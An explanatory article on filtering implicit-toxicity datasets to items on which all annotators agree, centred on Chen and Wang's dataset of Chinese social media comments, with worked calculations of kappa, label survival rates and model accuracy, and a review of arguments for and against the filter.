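# Requiring full annotator agreement in datasets of implicit toxicity

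## Implicit toxicity and how agreement between annotators is measured

Toxic language conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas. Researchers train and test software to detect it using datasets of texts with labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". The people who assign the labels, known as annotators, often disagree, especially when an insult is implied rather than stated. Some dataset builders therefore keep only the texts that every annotator labelled the same way. Chen and Wang (2025) did this with 3,097 pairs of Chinese social media posts and comments in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*. Requiring unanimity, also called the full-agreement filter, makes the labels more dependable, but it also removes texts, shifts the proportions of the labels and changes what a model's score on the data means.

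### Explicit and implicit toxicity

The distinction between explicit and implicit abuse owes much to *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which classifies abusive language by whether it targets a particular person or a whole group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. The paper defines explicit abuse as "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", and slurs are the standard case. Implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse", because sarcasm, ambiguous words or a lack of swearing obscures it. One of the paper's examples is a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, which looks like a compliment until the reader learns that it was a reply to a beauty pageant contestant who had just fumbled a question.

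Toxicity is explicit when the words state the toxic meaning and implicit when the reader has to infer it. This distinction does not depend on rude vocabulary. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) discusses a sentence calling for the eviction of all Jews from "white countries", which contains no slur but states its meaning outright. The sentence comes from a corpus of *implicit* hate speech, so dataset builders draw the line in different places.

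Readers may have to supply much of a comment's meaning themselves, as a mild invented example shows. Someone posts that his sister has passed her driving test, and a stranger comments, "I'll warn the pedestrians." The same sentence would be an offer of help under a notice about a marathon closing the high street. Here, the reader infers that the sister is the danger, because people give warnings about dangers and she is the only new thing on the road. Nothing in the post suggests that she drives badly. A reader who knows the stereotype about women drivers can use it to explain the warning and read the comment as a put-down of women, while another reader takes it as the joke people make about any new driver.

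Linguists use the term pragmatic inference for this kind of reasoning, in which people work out what a speaker means from the words, the context and shared knowledge. Software has trouble with it, since cues that help detect explicit toxicity may not help detect implicit toxicity. *RAGing Against Misogyny*, a 2026 paper on explaining implicit misogyny, cites earlier work in which information about the people and groups named in a text could improve detection of explicit hate speech but worsen detection of implicit hate speech. Annotators have trouble too. Waseem and colleagues judged implicit abuse considerably harder to annotate, and Schouten and colleagues call it partly subjective, because different people can read different implications into the same text.

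### From votes to a dataset

To build a labelled dataset, researchers collect texts, define the labels and write guidelines for applying them. They usually try the guidelines on a small batch, discuss the results with the annotators and revise. Two or more annotators then label each item independently. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, who reviewed 591 papers introducing text datasets, recommend repeating this cycle batch by batch until the quality is good enough. At the end the researchers hold several judgements per item and need a rule for turning them into a dataset. Five rules matter here:

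- Full agreement keeps an item only if all its annotators gave it the same label.
- Majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its annotators chose.
- Any-annotator-flags marks an item toxic if at least one annotator called it toxic.
- Adjudication settles a disagreement by discussion or by a further expert, and the item stays with one label.
- A label distribution records the share of annotators who chose each label, in place of a single label.

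Suppose three annotators judge five comments and disagree on two of them, B and C. An expert then decides the labels for those two and sides with the minority both times.

| Comment | Toxic votes | Full agreement | Majority vote | Any annotator flags | Adjudication | Label distribution (toxic / non-toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | 1.00 / 0.00 |
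| B | 2 of 3 | removed | toxic | toxic | non-toxic | 0.67 / 0.33 |
| C | 1 of 3 | removed | non-toxic | toxic | toxic | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| D | 0 of 3 | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| E | 0 of 3 | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Toxic share | 6 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 on average |

Here, majority vote and adjudication label the same share of comments as toxic, but not the same comments. Only the label distribution shows that annotators disagreed on B and C.

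All five rules are used in practice. Klie and colleagues found that most projects settle disagreements by majority vote. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023), a review of 54 Arabic datasets, reports that teams with two annotators generally bring in a third to resolve disagreements, while four of the works it cites excluded the items with differing labels. Only six of the 54 datasets include every annotator's original labels, which are needed to apply a different rule later.

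The number of annotators who must flag a post for it to count as toxic can change a dataset drastically. Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, had three annotators label each of 21,000 tweets. If one flag is enough, 9,255 tweets count as toxic, compared with 4,424 if two are needed and 1,490 if all three are. Their strictest rule counts a tweet with one or two flags as non-toxic, whereas a full-agreement filter would remove it. Leite and colleagues used the one-flag rule for their experiments, reasoning that a post should be flagged if it makes anyone uncomfortable.

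### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, since two people who label at random will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain the formula as the ratio of the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached to the most they could have reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

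Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. They agree that 45 are toxic and 45 are non-toxic, and they disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling five of them toxic. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used "toxic" half the time, so by chance they would both say "toxic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and both say "non-toxic" on another 0.25. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

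Now make toxic comments rare and leave the number of disagreements alone:

| | Balanced comments | Mostly non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say toxic | 45 | 2 |
| Both say non-toxic | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree (half in each direction) | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement, Po | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, Pe | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

When toxicity is rare and two annotators each label 93 of 100 comments "non-toxic", they would agree on about 87% of the comments by chance (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Agreement can exceed that level by only about 13 percentage points, and ten disagreements remove 10 of them.

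The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) examines two vets' judgements of whether 60 dogs' left eyes were sound enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, and passed nearly all of them, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the figures so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between pass and fail, kappa rose to 0.77.

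Researchers differ over how to treat such results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes kappa as potentially "deflated" when one label dominates, and reports raw agreement beside it. Klie and colleagues discourage using raw agreement, especially as the only measure. Reporting both seems right, but the low kappa in the table partly reflects real disagreement. Of the 12 comments that at least one annotator called toxic, only 2 were called toxic by both. Their 90% agreement comes almost entirely from harmless comments, so it provides little reassurance about a dataset meant to capture toxicity.

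For more than two annotators, Fleiss' kappa compares every pair of votes on an item. On comment B above, one pair out of three matches. Across the five comments, the average share of matching pairs is 0.73, chance agreement is 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle missing labels and ordered scales. For the Brazilian tweets, alpha ranged from 0.48 for racism to 0.68 for LGBTQ+phobia. Researchers commonly treat labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable, although Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

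These figures have to be calculated before filtering, because a full-agreement filter removes every item that annotators disagreed on, which makes raw agreement on the rest 100%.

### Class balance and model scores

Class balance is the proportion of each label in a dataset. It affects models' scores in much the same way as it affects agreement between annotators. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. If 80 of 100 comments are non-toxic, a program that answers "non-toxic" every time is 80% accurate. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader also knows this score, called the majority-class baseline.

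F1 combines precision and recall. For the toxic class, precision is the share of comments the model classified as toxic that are labeled toxic, and recall is the share of comments labeled toxic that the model classified as toxic. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 averages the same scores in proportion to the size of each class.

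Suppose a detector finds 15 of the 20 toxic comments and wrongly flags 20 of the 80 others:

| | Accuracy | F1, toxic | F1, non-toxic | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-toxic" | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Detector | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The detector has lower accuracy than a program that flags nothing as toxic. Its macro F1 is much higher, but its weighted F1 is only slightly higher because the large non-toxic class dominates the weighted average. Chen and Wang report both accuracy and F1 because their classes are unequal in size.

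The rule for combining votes can change the baseline accuracy even when the tweets and votes stay the same. On the Brazilian tweets, always answering "non-toxic" would be 56% accurate if one flag makes a tweet toxic, and 93% accurate if three flags are required.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement measures concern reliability, which is whether other annotators following the same guidelines would label the items the same way. Validity is whether a label or score measures what it is supposed to measure. If guidelines defined a toxic comment as one containing a swear word, two careful annotators would agree almost perfectly, but both would miss the remark about the pedestrians because it contains no swear word.

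Artstein and Poesio regard reliability as a precondition for showing validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. But they add that good agreement cannot guarantee validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the texts rather than poor work by the annotators, which is directly relevant to implied meaning. In that case, a single label for each text would be a questionable measurement, however the researchers arrived at it.

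A detector's F1 score can also be perfectly repeatable and still poorly measure how well it recognises implicit toxicity, if the test comments are unlike those it will be used on.

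## A dataset cut from 4,000 comments to the 3,097 on which two experts agreed

Chen and Wang wanted comments whose toxicity a model could not detect by looking for particular words. They argued that existing test sets often contain obvious cues, such as slurs or the names of groups, and often leave out the post a comment answers. So they collected their own data from the social media platforms Weibo and RedNote. Censors watch discussion of feminism closely on both, which gives users who want to insult women or men a reason to do it indirectly.

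### Collecting and labelling the comments

The 55 search keywords came from users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu who had described what they read on the platforms. Chen and Wang stress that the keywords are often harmless, and many are ("outfit of the day", "ocean"). Others are already contentious, including "bride price", "gender antagonism" and "leftover women", a disparaging term for women who are still single. On 19 and 20 July 2024 they collected ten posts per keyword and the top ten comments on each post, at most 5,500 comments in all. They then manually removed duplicates, comments made up of pictures or emoji, and explicitly toxic comments, but kept harmless ones. This left 4,000 pairs of a post and a comment on it.

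Each pair was to get one of four labels. The paper gives an example of each:

- Non-toxic: a post describes a girlfriend who hid an affair, and the comment advises breaking up with her and running.
- Women-targeted toxicity: a post complains that a girlfriend is threatening to leave unless she gets a ring that would cost a year's savings. The comment points out that 400,000 would buy a rather good freezer.
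- Men-targeted toxicity: a post mocks the idea that men can't cook, given that chefs are all men. The comment asks whether men were born to amuse the writer, and replaces the character for "man" with one that sounds the same and refers to a cut of beef.
- Anti-toxicity, meaning opposition to discrimination: a post about relatives who favour boys warns against stirring up antagonism between the sexes. The comment replies that the people who favour boys cause the antagonism, not the people who point it out.

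The freezer comment contains no insult and doesn't mention the girlfriend. The reader has to work out that the freezer is for her body.

Two linguistics postgraduates who specialised in pragmatics labelled the data. A senior researcher first labelled 52 examples and discussed her reasons with them, without presenting her labels as the correct answers. The postgraduates then practised on another 30 and discussed those too. Chen and Wang say that the training focused on "justifiable" labels because "there is no right or wrong for toxicity". Once the whole set was labelled, the researchers kept the 3,097 pairs that both postgraduates had labelled the same way and dropped the other 903.

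Chen and Wang say they made this cut because toxicity judgements are subjective, reflecting each person's experience and understanding of social norms. Members of a community share some of these judgements, but the shared ones may represent only the dominant views about gender and marginalise minority voices. Chen and Wang consider this problem outside the scope of their study, so they use only the pairs on which both experts agreed.

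This works as a way of limiting a study, but it is an odd argument for the filter. If shared judgements lean towards dominant views, so does a dataset built from them, and dropping the disputed pairs does nothing to correct that. The first version Chen and Wang posted, in March 2025, has the same filter and counts but gives no reason for keeping only agreed pairs. They added the reason in their August 2025 revision, and the account of the training only in the version published that November.

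### What the filter did to the data

The agreed pairs break down as follows:

| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 2,148 | 69.4% |
| Women-targeted toxicity | 682 | 22.0% |
| Men-targeted toxicity | 193 | 6.2% |
| Anti-toxicity | 74 | 2.4% |
| Total | 3,097 | 100% |

Chen and Wang report no measure of agreement and do not describe the pairs they dropped, but their counts show a good deal about both. The figures below are calculated from those counts, assuming the total was exactly 4,000, and do not appear in their paper.

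Raw agreement was 77.4% (3,097 of 4,000 pairs), so the filter removed 22.6% of the pairs. It can't have affected all labels equally. Two experts who disagree can't both have chosen "non-toxic", so at least one chose another label for each of the 903 dropped pairs. The experts also agreed on a label other than "non-toxic" for 949 pairs. In total, at least one expert considered 1,852 pairs toxic or anti-toxic, and the filter kept only 949 of them.

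| | At least one expert chose it | Both chose it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label other than "non-toxic" | 1,852 | 949 | 51% |
| "Non-toxic" | 2,148 to 3,051 | 2,148 | 70% to 100% |

The second row is a range because the counts do not show how many disputes involved the label "non-toxic". If all 903 did, 70% of the pairs that at least one expert called non-toxic were kept. If some disputes were about which sex a comment insulted, the rate was higher. Either way, a comment that at least one expert labeled something other than "non-toxic" had about an even chance of staying in the dataset. A unanimity rule generally removes a larger share of rarer labels, so this gap doesn't show that the experts were careless. But the losses fell mostly on the comments with implied meanings, which were the reason for building the dataset.

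The filter's effect on the proportion of toxic comments is less clear. In the filtered set, 875 of 3,097 comments (28.3%) are toxic, meaning women-targeted or men-targeted. Depending on how the 903 disputed comments were resolved, the toxic share of the full 4,000 could be anywhere from 21.9%, if none of them were toxic, to 44.5%, if all were. The filtered set understates the share of toxicity in the collected comments if more than about 255 of the dropped comments were toxic, and overstates it if fewer were.

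If one toxic vote were enough to label a pair toxic, the share would probably be near the top of that range. A dropped pair had no toxic vote only if one expert chose "non-toxic" and the other "anti-toxic". This was probably uncommon, since "anti-toxic" was by far the rarest label among the agreed pairs.

Kappa requires an assumption about what the disputes were. Suppose that every dispute set "non-toxic" against one of the other three labels, that those three came up in the same proportions as among the agreed pairs, and that each expert took the "non-toxic" side half the time. Each expert then called 65.0% of the pairs non-toxic, 25.2% women-targeted, 7.1% men-targeted and 2.7% anti-toxic. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives a chance agreement of 0.491, so

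κ = (0.774 − 0.491) / (1 − 0.491) = 0.56

Given these counts, kappa must be between 0.54 and 0.66, whatever the 903 disputes were about. With two annotators and this many items, Krippendorff's alpha is practically never higher than kappa, so the labelling would also have missed the customary 0.667 threshold for alpha. A moderate kappa is unsurprising for comments chosen because their toxicity is implicit. Still, two specialists who had trained together disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs, and a reader can't tell this from the remaining 3,097 alone.

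### How the models scored

Chen and Wang used the 3,097 pairs to test a new way of prompting language models, which they call the Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC). It draws on relevance theory, an account by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the intended meaning. The two experts wrote out their reasoning for 400 of the toxic comments in six steps based on the theory, and another specialist checked and edited it. The researchers then added these steps to a prompt one at a time. The first two made the models worse than a plain question did, so they dropped those and reworked the rest into five instructions:

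1. Explain any metaphors and words with special meanings in the comment.
2. Explain its literal meaning.
3. Identify anything in it that contradicts gender equality.
4. Judge whether it contains gender discrimination.
5. Choose one of the four labels.

They compared this prompt and three variations on it with five simpler prompts. The simplest, zero-shot, gives the model the post and the comment and asks it to choose a label, with no examples or guidance. Others add three labelled examples, a set of safety rules, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees worked examples of everyday reasoning and then reasons step by step. The table shows all five models' accuracy in per cent. An asterisk marks scores above the majority-class baseline of 69.4%.

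| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-v2.5 | DeepSeek-v3 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.95 | 55.03 | 44.97 | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| Three examples | 61.04 | 65.95 | 35.31 | 39.67 | 56.00 |
| Chain of thought | 58.46 | 47.00 | 51.61 | 61.78 | 54.29 |
| Safety rules | 72.18* | 61.72 | 52.10 | 63.67 | 58.84 |
| Rules and chain of thought | 65.49 | 51.13 | 64.20 | 66.46 | 60.43 |
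| PIC, one worked example only | 69.56* | 51.26 | 55.00 | 56.55 | 57.36 |
| PIC steps | 76.21* | 68.82 | 64.88 | 74.37* | 55.87 |
| PIC steps and three worked examples | 74.21* | 53.84 | 71.01* | 73.66* | 59.23 |
| PIC steps and safety rules | 77.24* | 69.24 | 66.95 | 78.76* | 56.39 |

The steps raise the accuracy of four models by 12 to 20 percentage points over the zero-shot prompt, and combining them with the safety rules increases GPT-4o's accuracy from 63.95% to 77.24%. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, the only one of the five models built specifically for reasoning, hardly changes with any prompt. Because every prompt was tested on the same 3,097 pairs, the filter cannot explain the differences between prompts. The test set includes the 400 comments used to develop the steps, which make up 13% of the pairs and nearly half of the toxic ones. The instructions are too general to reveal particular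 answers, but a separate set of comments would have been a better test.

The absolute scores look weaker. Every zero-shot score is below the majority-class baseline, and only 9 of the 45 combinations of model and prompt beat it, eight of them using some form of PIC. Chen and Wang write that without PIC all the models "struggle to achieve an accuracy rate above chance", but they don't define chance. Random guessing among four labels would be right 25% of the time, and every score in the table is higher. They also write that QwQ-32B was never above chance, though it reached 60.43%. These statements would both be true if "chance" meant the majority-class baseline, which is the obvious candidate.

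A model that scores below the baseline has mislabeled many comments that both experts considered harmless, though it may still have learned something. DeepSeek-v2.5 got about 1,704 pairs wrong with the zero-shot prompt. Only 949 pairs had a label other than "non-toxic", so at least 755 of its errors were on harmless comments.

The models look better on F1. Chen and Wang do not say which average they use, but it is probably weighted F1, because their figures are so close to accuracy. Always answering "non-toxic" would then score 0.57, compared with 0.68 for zero-shot GPT-4o.

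The wording of the question may also have lowered the models' scores. The models were asked whether a comment discriminates against women, discriminates against men, opposes discrimination or does none of these. A joke about murdering a girlfriend is toxic by most definitions, but a model that answers "no discrimination" may be taking the question literally.

All five models failed on about 7.5% of the pairs, or roughly 230. Chen and Wang found that these often involve taking on someone else's perspective, as when a man writes in a woman's voice to mock how women behave. Both experts had agreed on these pairs too, so the filter didn't remove every difficult pair.

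None of these scores applies to the 4,000 comments as collected. At 77.24%, GPT-4o labelled about 2,392 pairs correctly. If someone had settled the 903 disputes, its accuracy on the full set would be 59.8% if it got all of them wrong, 71.1% if it got half right, and 82.4% if it got all of them right. The majority-class baseline would fall between 53.7% and 76.3%, depending on how many disputed comments turned out to be non-toxic. GPT-4o could therefore do somewhat better on the full set than its published score, or far worse. The published counts can't narrow this range, but evidence from other datasets on how models handle contested items can.

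### An agreed label that a reader could dispute

The filter guarantees only that two people chose the same label, and a third might have chosen differently. Chen and Wang reproduce a comment replying to a post that asked why "mama's boy" is an insult when "daddy's girl" is a compliment. The commenter says that a mama's boy has a strong mother who is not easily taken advantage of, that people try to discredit the term for this reason, and that many people envy mama's boys. Both experts labelled the comment toxic towards women.

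According to Chen and Wang, the important words are those about being taken advantage of. They read the comment as an attack on women who refuse to marry a mama's boy, implying that women marry to get money out of the man's family. This reading is plausible if the reader knows that complaints about mama's boys often come from girlfriends and wives. But the comment mentions neither women who refuse to marry nor money, so the experts' label depends on who the reader thinks "people" are. Another reader could take the comment as a defence of close families, or even as praise for strong mothers, and label it non-toxic.

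The two experts had discussed 82 examples with the same senior researcher before they started labeling. Such training is normal and makes labels more consistent, but it also makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence of how anyone else would read a comment.

The same comment shows that different readings can lead to the same label. A model prompted with the PIC steps also answered that it was toxic towards women, but because it took the comment to imply that strong mothers harm their sons. Chen and Wang point out that this reasoning missed the crucial words, yet the answer still counts as correct. Two human annotators could also agree on a label while interpreting the comment differently, and a filter that compares only labels would keep it.

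A small change in the prompt could change a model's interpretation of a comment. GPT-4o labelled the comment with the beef pun as opposing discrimination when it was prompted to reason step by step, as non-discriminatory when it was given one worked example, and as discriminating against men when it followed the PIC steps. Only the last label matches the experts', but the first isn't absurd, since the post was making fun of a stereotype and the comment could be doing the same.

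### Newer models and later use of the data

The models that Chen and Wang tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 4,735 multiple-choice questions about indirect and playful Chinese comments. The best of the eight models answered 81.42% correctly and the average was 68.70%, while people got 90.8% on a sample of the questions. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because the models chose among five interpretations of a comment instead of labelling its toxicity. But they do suggest that implied meaning in Chinese comments was still difficult for many models in 2026. Hong and colleagues also filtered their data, keeping only comments whose meaning a reader could recover from the context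 and rejecting questions for reasons that included ambiguity between several answers.

Xi Chen, the first author of the 2025 dataset paper, has since applied the same rule on a much larger scale. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of prompts and replies that annotators had judged morally. They kept only the 26% of samples on which all annotators agreed, so the rule removed about three quarters of this corpus, compared with less than a quarter of the Chinese comments. They gave nearly the same reason as before, that moral judgements are subjective and that accounting for this was beyond the scope of the research.

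Other researchers do not seem to have used the 3,097 pairs in 2026. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Xi Chen co-wrote, builds on pragmatic inference but tests it on three established English-language benchmarks. The overview table of Chinese datasets in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not include the pairs.

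The dropped comments are probably not public. Chen and Wang link to a repository for what they call the full dataset, but its name, PIC_3097_data, suggests that it holds only the agreed pairs. They mention no release of the other 903 or of the two experts' separate labels. With those labels, anyone could calculate kappa and each label's survival rate exactly, instead of relying on the ranges above. Collecting the comments again would be difficult. When Chen and Wang searched both platforms and Google for the pairs seven months after the original search, the exact pairs no longer appeared in the immediate results.

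## The case for keeping only what experts agree on

A test compares a model's answers with a key, so every item needs a defensible answer. Many of the 903 pairs that Chen and Wang dropped may not have one. Suppose they had kept those pairs and labeled each by picking one of the two experts' labels at random. A model that got all 3,097 agreed pairs right, and always gave one of the experts' two labels on the rest, would match only about half of the disputed labels. It would score about 88.7%, and could score higher only by chance.

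Random labels would also make models look more alike than they are. If one model is right on 90% of the agreed pairs and another on 80%, and each matches half of the disputed labels, they score 81.0% and 73.2% on the full 4,000 pairs, a gap of less than eight points instead of ten.

Another reason to want agreement is that the toxicity is implied. No single word makes the freezer comment toxic. The evidence for its toxicity is that readers who know the language and the setting understand it that way. If one trained reader finds an insult in a comment and another finds none, the first may have imagined it. A second reader is the simplest check on this, and researchers need one anyway to measure agreement.

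### Hard items as coin flips

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman formalize the argument. They assume that a dataset contains easy items, which all annotators label alike, and hard items, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin that may be biased and may differ from other annotators' coins. In their earlier work on metaphor, annotators who revisited their own labels after four to eight weeks withdrew some of them, which is roughly what we would expect if they had been flipping coins.

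Researchers see only the disagreements. Two people flipping fair coins get the same result half the time, so for every hard item that produces a disagreement, about one more produces an agreement. If two annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, then about 100 of the 900 agreed items are probably hard as well, or 11%. At 95% confidence the figure could be as high as 13.8%. Adding annotators lowers it, because several coins seldom all land the same way. The table assumes two labels, each equally common:

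| Annotators | Items all agree on, out of 1,000 | Kappa | Hard items among the agreed ones, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.80 | 13.8% |
| 2 | 967 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 3 | 850 | 0.80 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 660 | 0.64 | 5% |

At the time, researchers commonly discarded a whole dataset if its kappa fell below about 0.67. Under this model, that practice is wasteful because five annotators with a kappa of 0.64 can supply 660 items that are cleaner than the 900 from two annotators with a kappa of 0.80.

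Beigman Klebanov and Beigman want hard items out of test data because the theory behind the labels cannot yet determine which label is correct, so comparisons of systems on those items depend partly on chance. If 125 of 900 test items are coin flips, two equally good systems could differ by 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, under a very cautious bound. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points. They would still study the hard items, and would add them to the test once a better theory settled their labels.

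The same reasoning gives an uncomfortable estimate for the Chinese comments, though Chen and Wang do not make it. If the two experts chose at random between two labels on every hard pair, about 900 of the 3,097 pairs they agreed on, or 29%, would be hard too. If they chose at random among all four labels, they would agree by chance less often, and the figure would be about 300 pairs, or 10%. Experts don't label at random, so neither figure is a measurement. But anyone who uses this model to defend the filter should also want more than two annotators.

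### Contested items in training data

In a companion paper, *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) asked what happens when a model learns from hard items. They define "hard case bias" as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data. Slips of attention are spread across a dataset and mostly cancel out, but hard items may cluster together. If annotators' guesses on those items happen to favor one label, they can shift the model's boundary between the two labels enough that it misclassifies some easy items nearby.

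The worst-case bias depends on how the model learns. If the model minimises the number of training errors, this bias shrinks as the dataset grows, but with 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, it could still be about 1%. For the voted perceptron, an older method that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, more data does not reduce the worst-case bias.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, tried this on real labels. Twenty annotators decided whether each new word in ten texts was related in meaning to an earlier word, and their kappa was 0.45. Words counted as easy if at least 17 annotators called them related or at least 18 called them unrelated, and as hard if the majority was smaller but still at least 60%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on different mixtures:

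| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy words | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard words | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard words | 62.0% | 62.6% |

The damage came from training the classifier on words like "deck". The word appeared in a text about an observation deck, but the dictionary database that the classifier relied on linked it to "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and buying someone can mean bribing them. Most annotators saw no connection. The classifier learned from such cases to give the database less weight, and it then missed real links such as the one between "stall" and "market".

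The harm was under two points, and the hard words slightly improved accuracy on other hard words. A builder who filters training data therefore loses some accuracy on unclear cases to gain accuracy on clear ones. The experiment also doesn't support requiring unanimity specifically. All twenty annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the words, so a full-agreement filter would have removed more than half of the easy ones.

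Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, ran a similar test on five tasks, including detecting political bias and rating the sadness of headlines, with labels from paid online workers. They removed low-agreement items from the training data but not from the test data. A moderate cut-off significantly improved results on four of the five tasks, although on one of these only for hard items. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, F1 rose from 0.513 to 0.543.

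A stricter cut-off did worse than no filter in all four tasks where it was tested, because it left too little training data. This weakens the case for requiring full agreement, the strictest possible cut-off. Online workers may also disagree because some are careless, and carelessness is less likely to explain disagreement between two trained linguists. The training argument therefore supports removing the most doubtful items, but it supports unanimity less strongly than the argument about tests does.

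### What cleaning changed in other benchmarks

Recent work on benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models, shows how much a bad answer key can matter. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One maths problem included the statement "you had 14 bags" of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the key gave the answer as 2.

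They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible. Four of them show how uneven the effect was:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Average errors per model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school maths) | 300 | 27 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
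| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Cleaning also exposed real model failures that the faulty questions had obscured. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. The models are old now, but the lesson about answer keys still applies. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an ambiguous question if every model's answer happens to match the key, because nobody then inspects the question.

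Such corrections can change scores by more than the gap between models. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models gained 7.5 to 10.8 points on ST-VQA, a set of questions about images, once acceptable answers no longer counted as wrong. The two closest models were 1.4 points apart, but the correction did not change the order of the models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing only the tasks with major faults from tests of AI agents moved scores enough to matter for rankings.

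Wrong labels can even favour the wrong model. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that one reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels he detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Land thinks the model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

These findings may not carry over to toxic comments, for two reasons. First, the errors may not explain the effect of removing flawed questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study in which removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random. The paper notes that the remaining questions may also differ in content and difficulty, which could have caused the change. Second, most of the questions removed for errors were demonstrably broken, whereas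 a Weibo comment that divides two experts is a real comment that somebody posted and others read. The cleaning studies show that indefensible answer keys distort scores, but they don't show that a comment has no defensible label whenever two experts disagree about it.

### Agreement in tests of implied meaning

Researchers who test pragmatic inference have used several versions of this rule. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can tell what a question implies in a particular setting. For example, when a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest wants the window closed. GPT-4o wrote the settings and possible interpretations, and 62 online workers chose among the interpretations. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five workers agreed.

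The workers' consensus differed from the intended meaning of GPT-4o's text on about 19% of normally sampled items. Without the workers, the answer key would have recorded that intended meaning instead of what readers understood.

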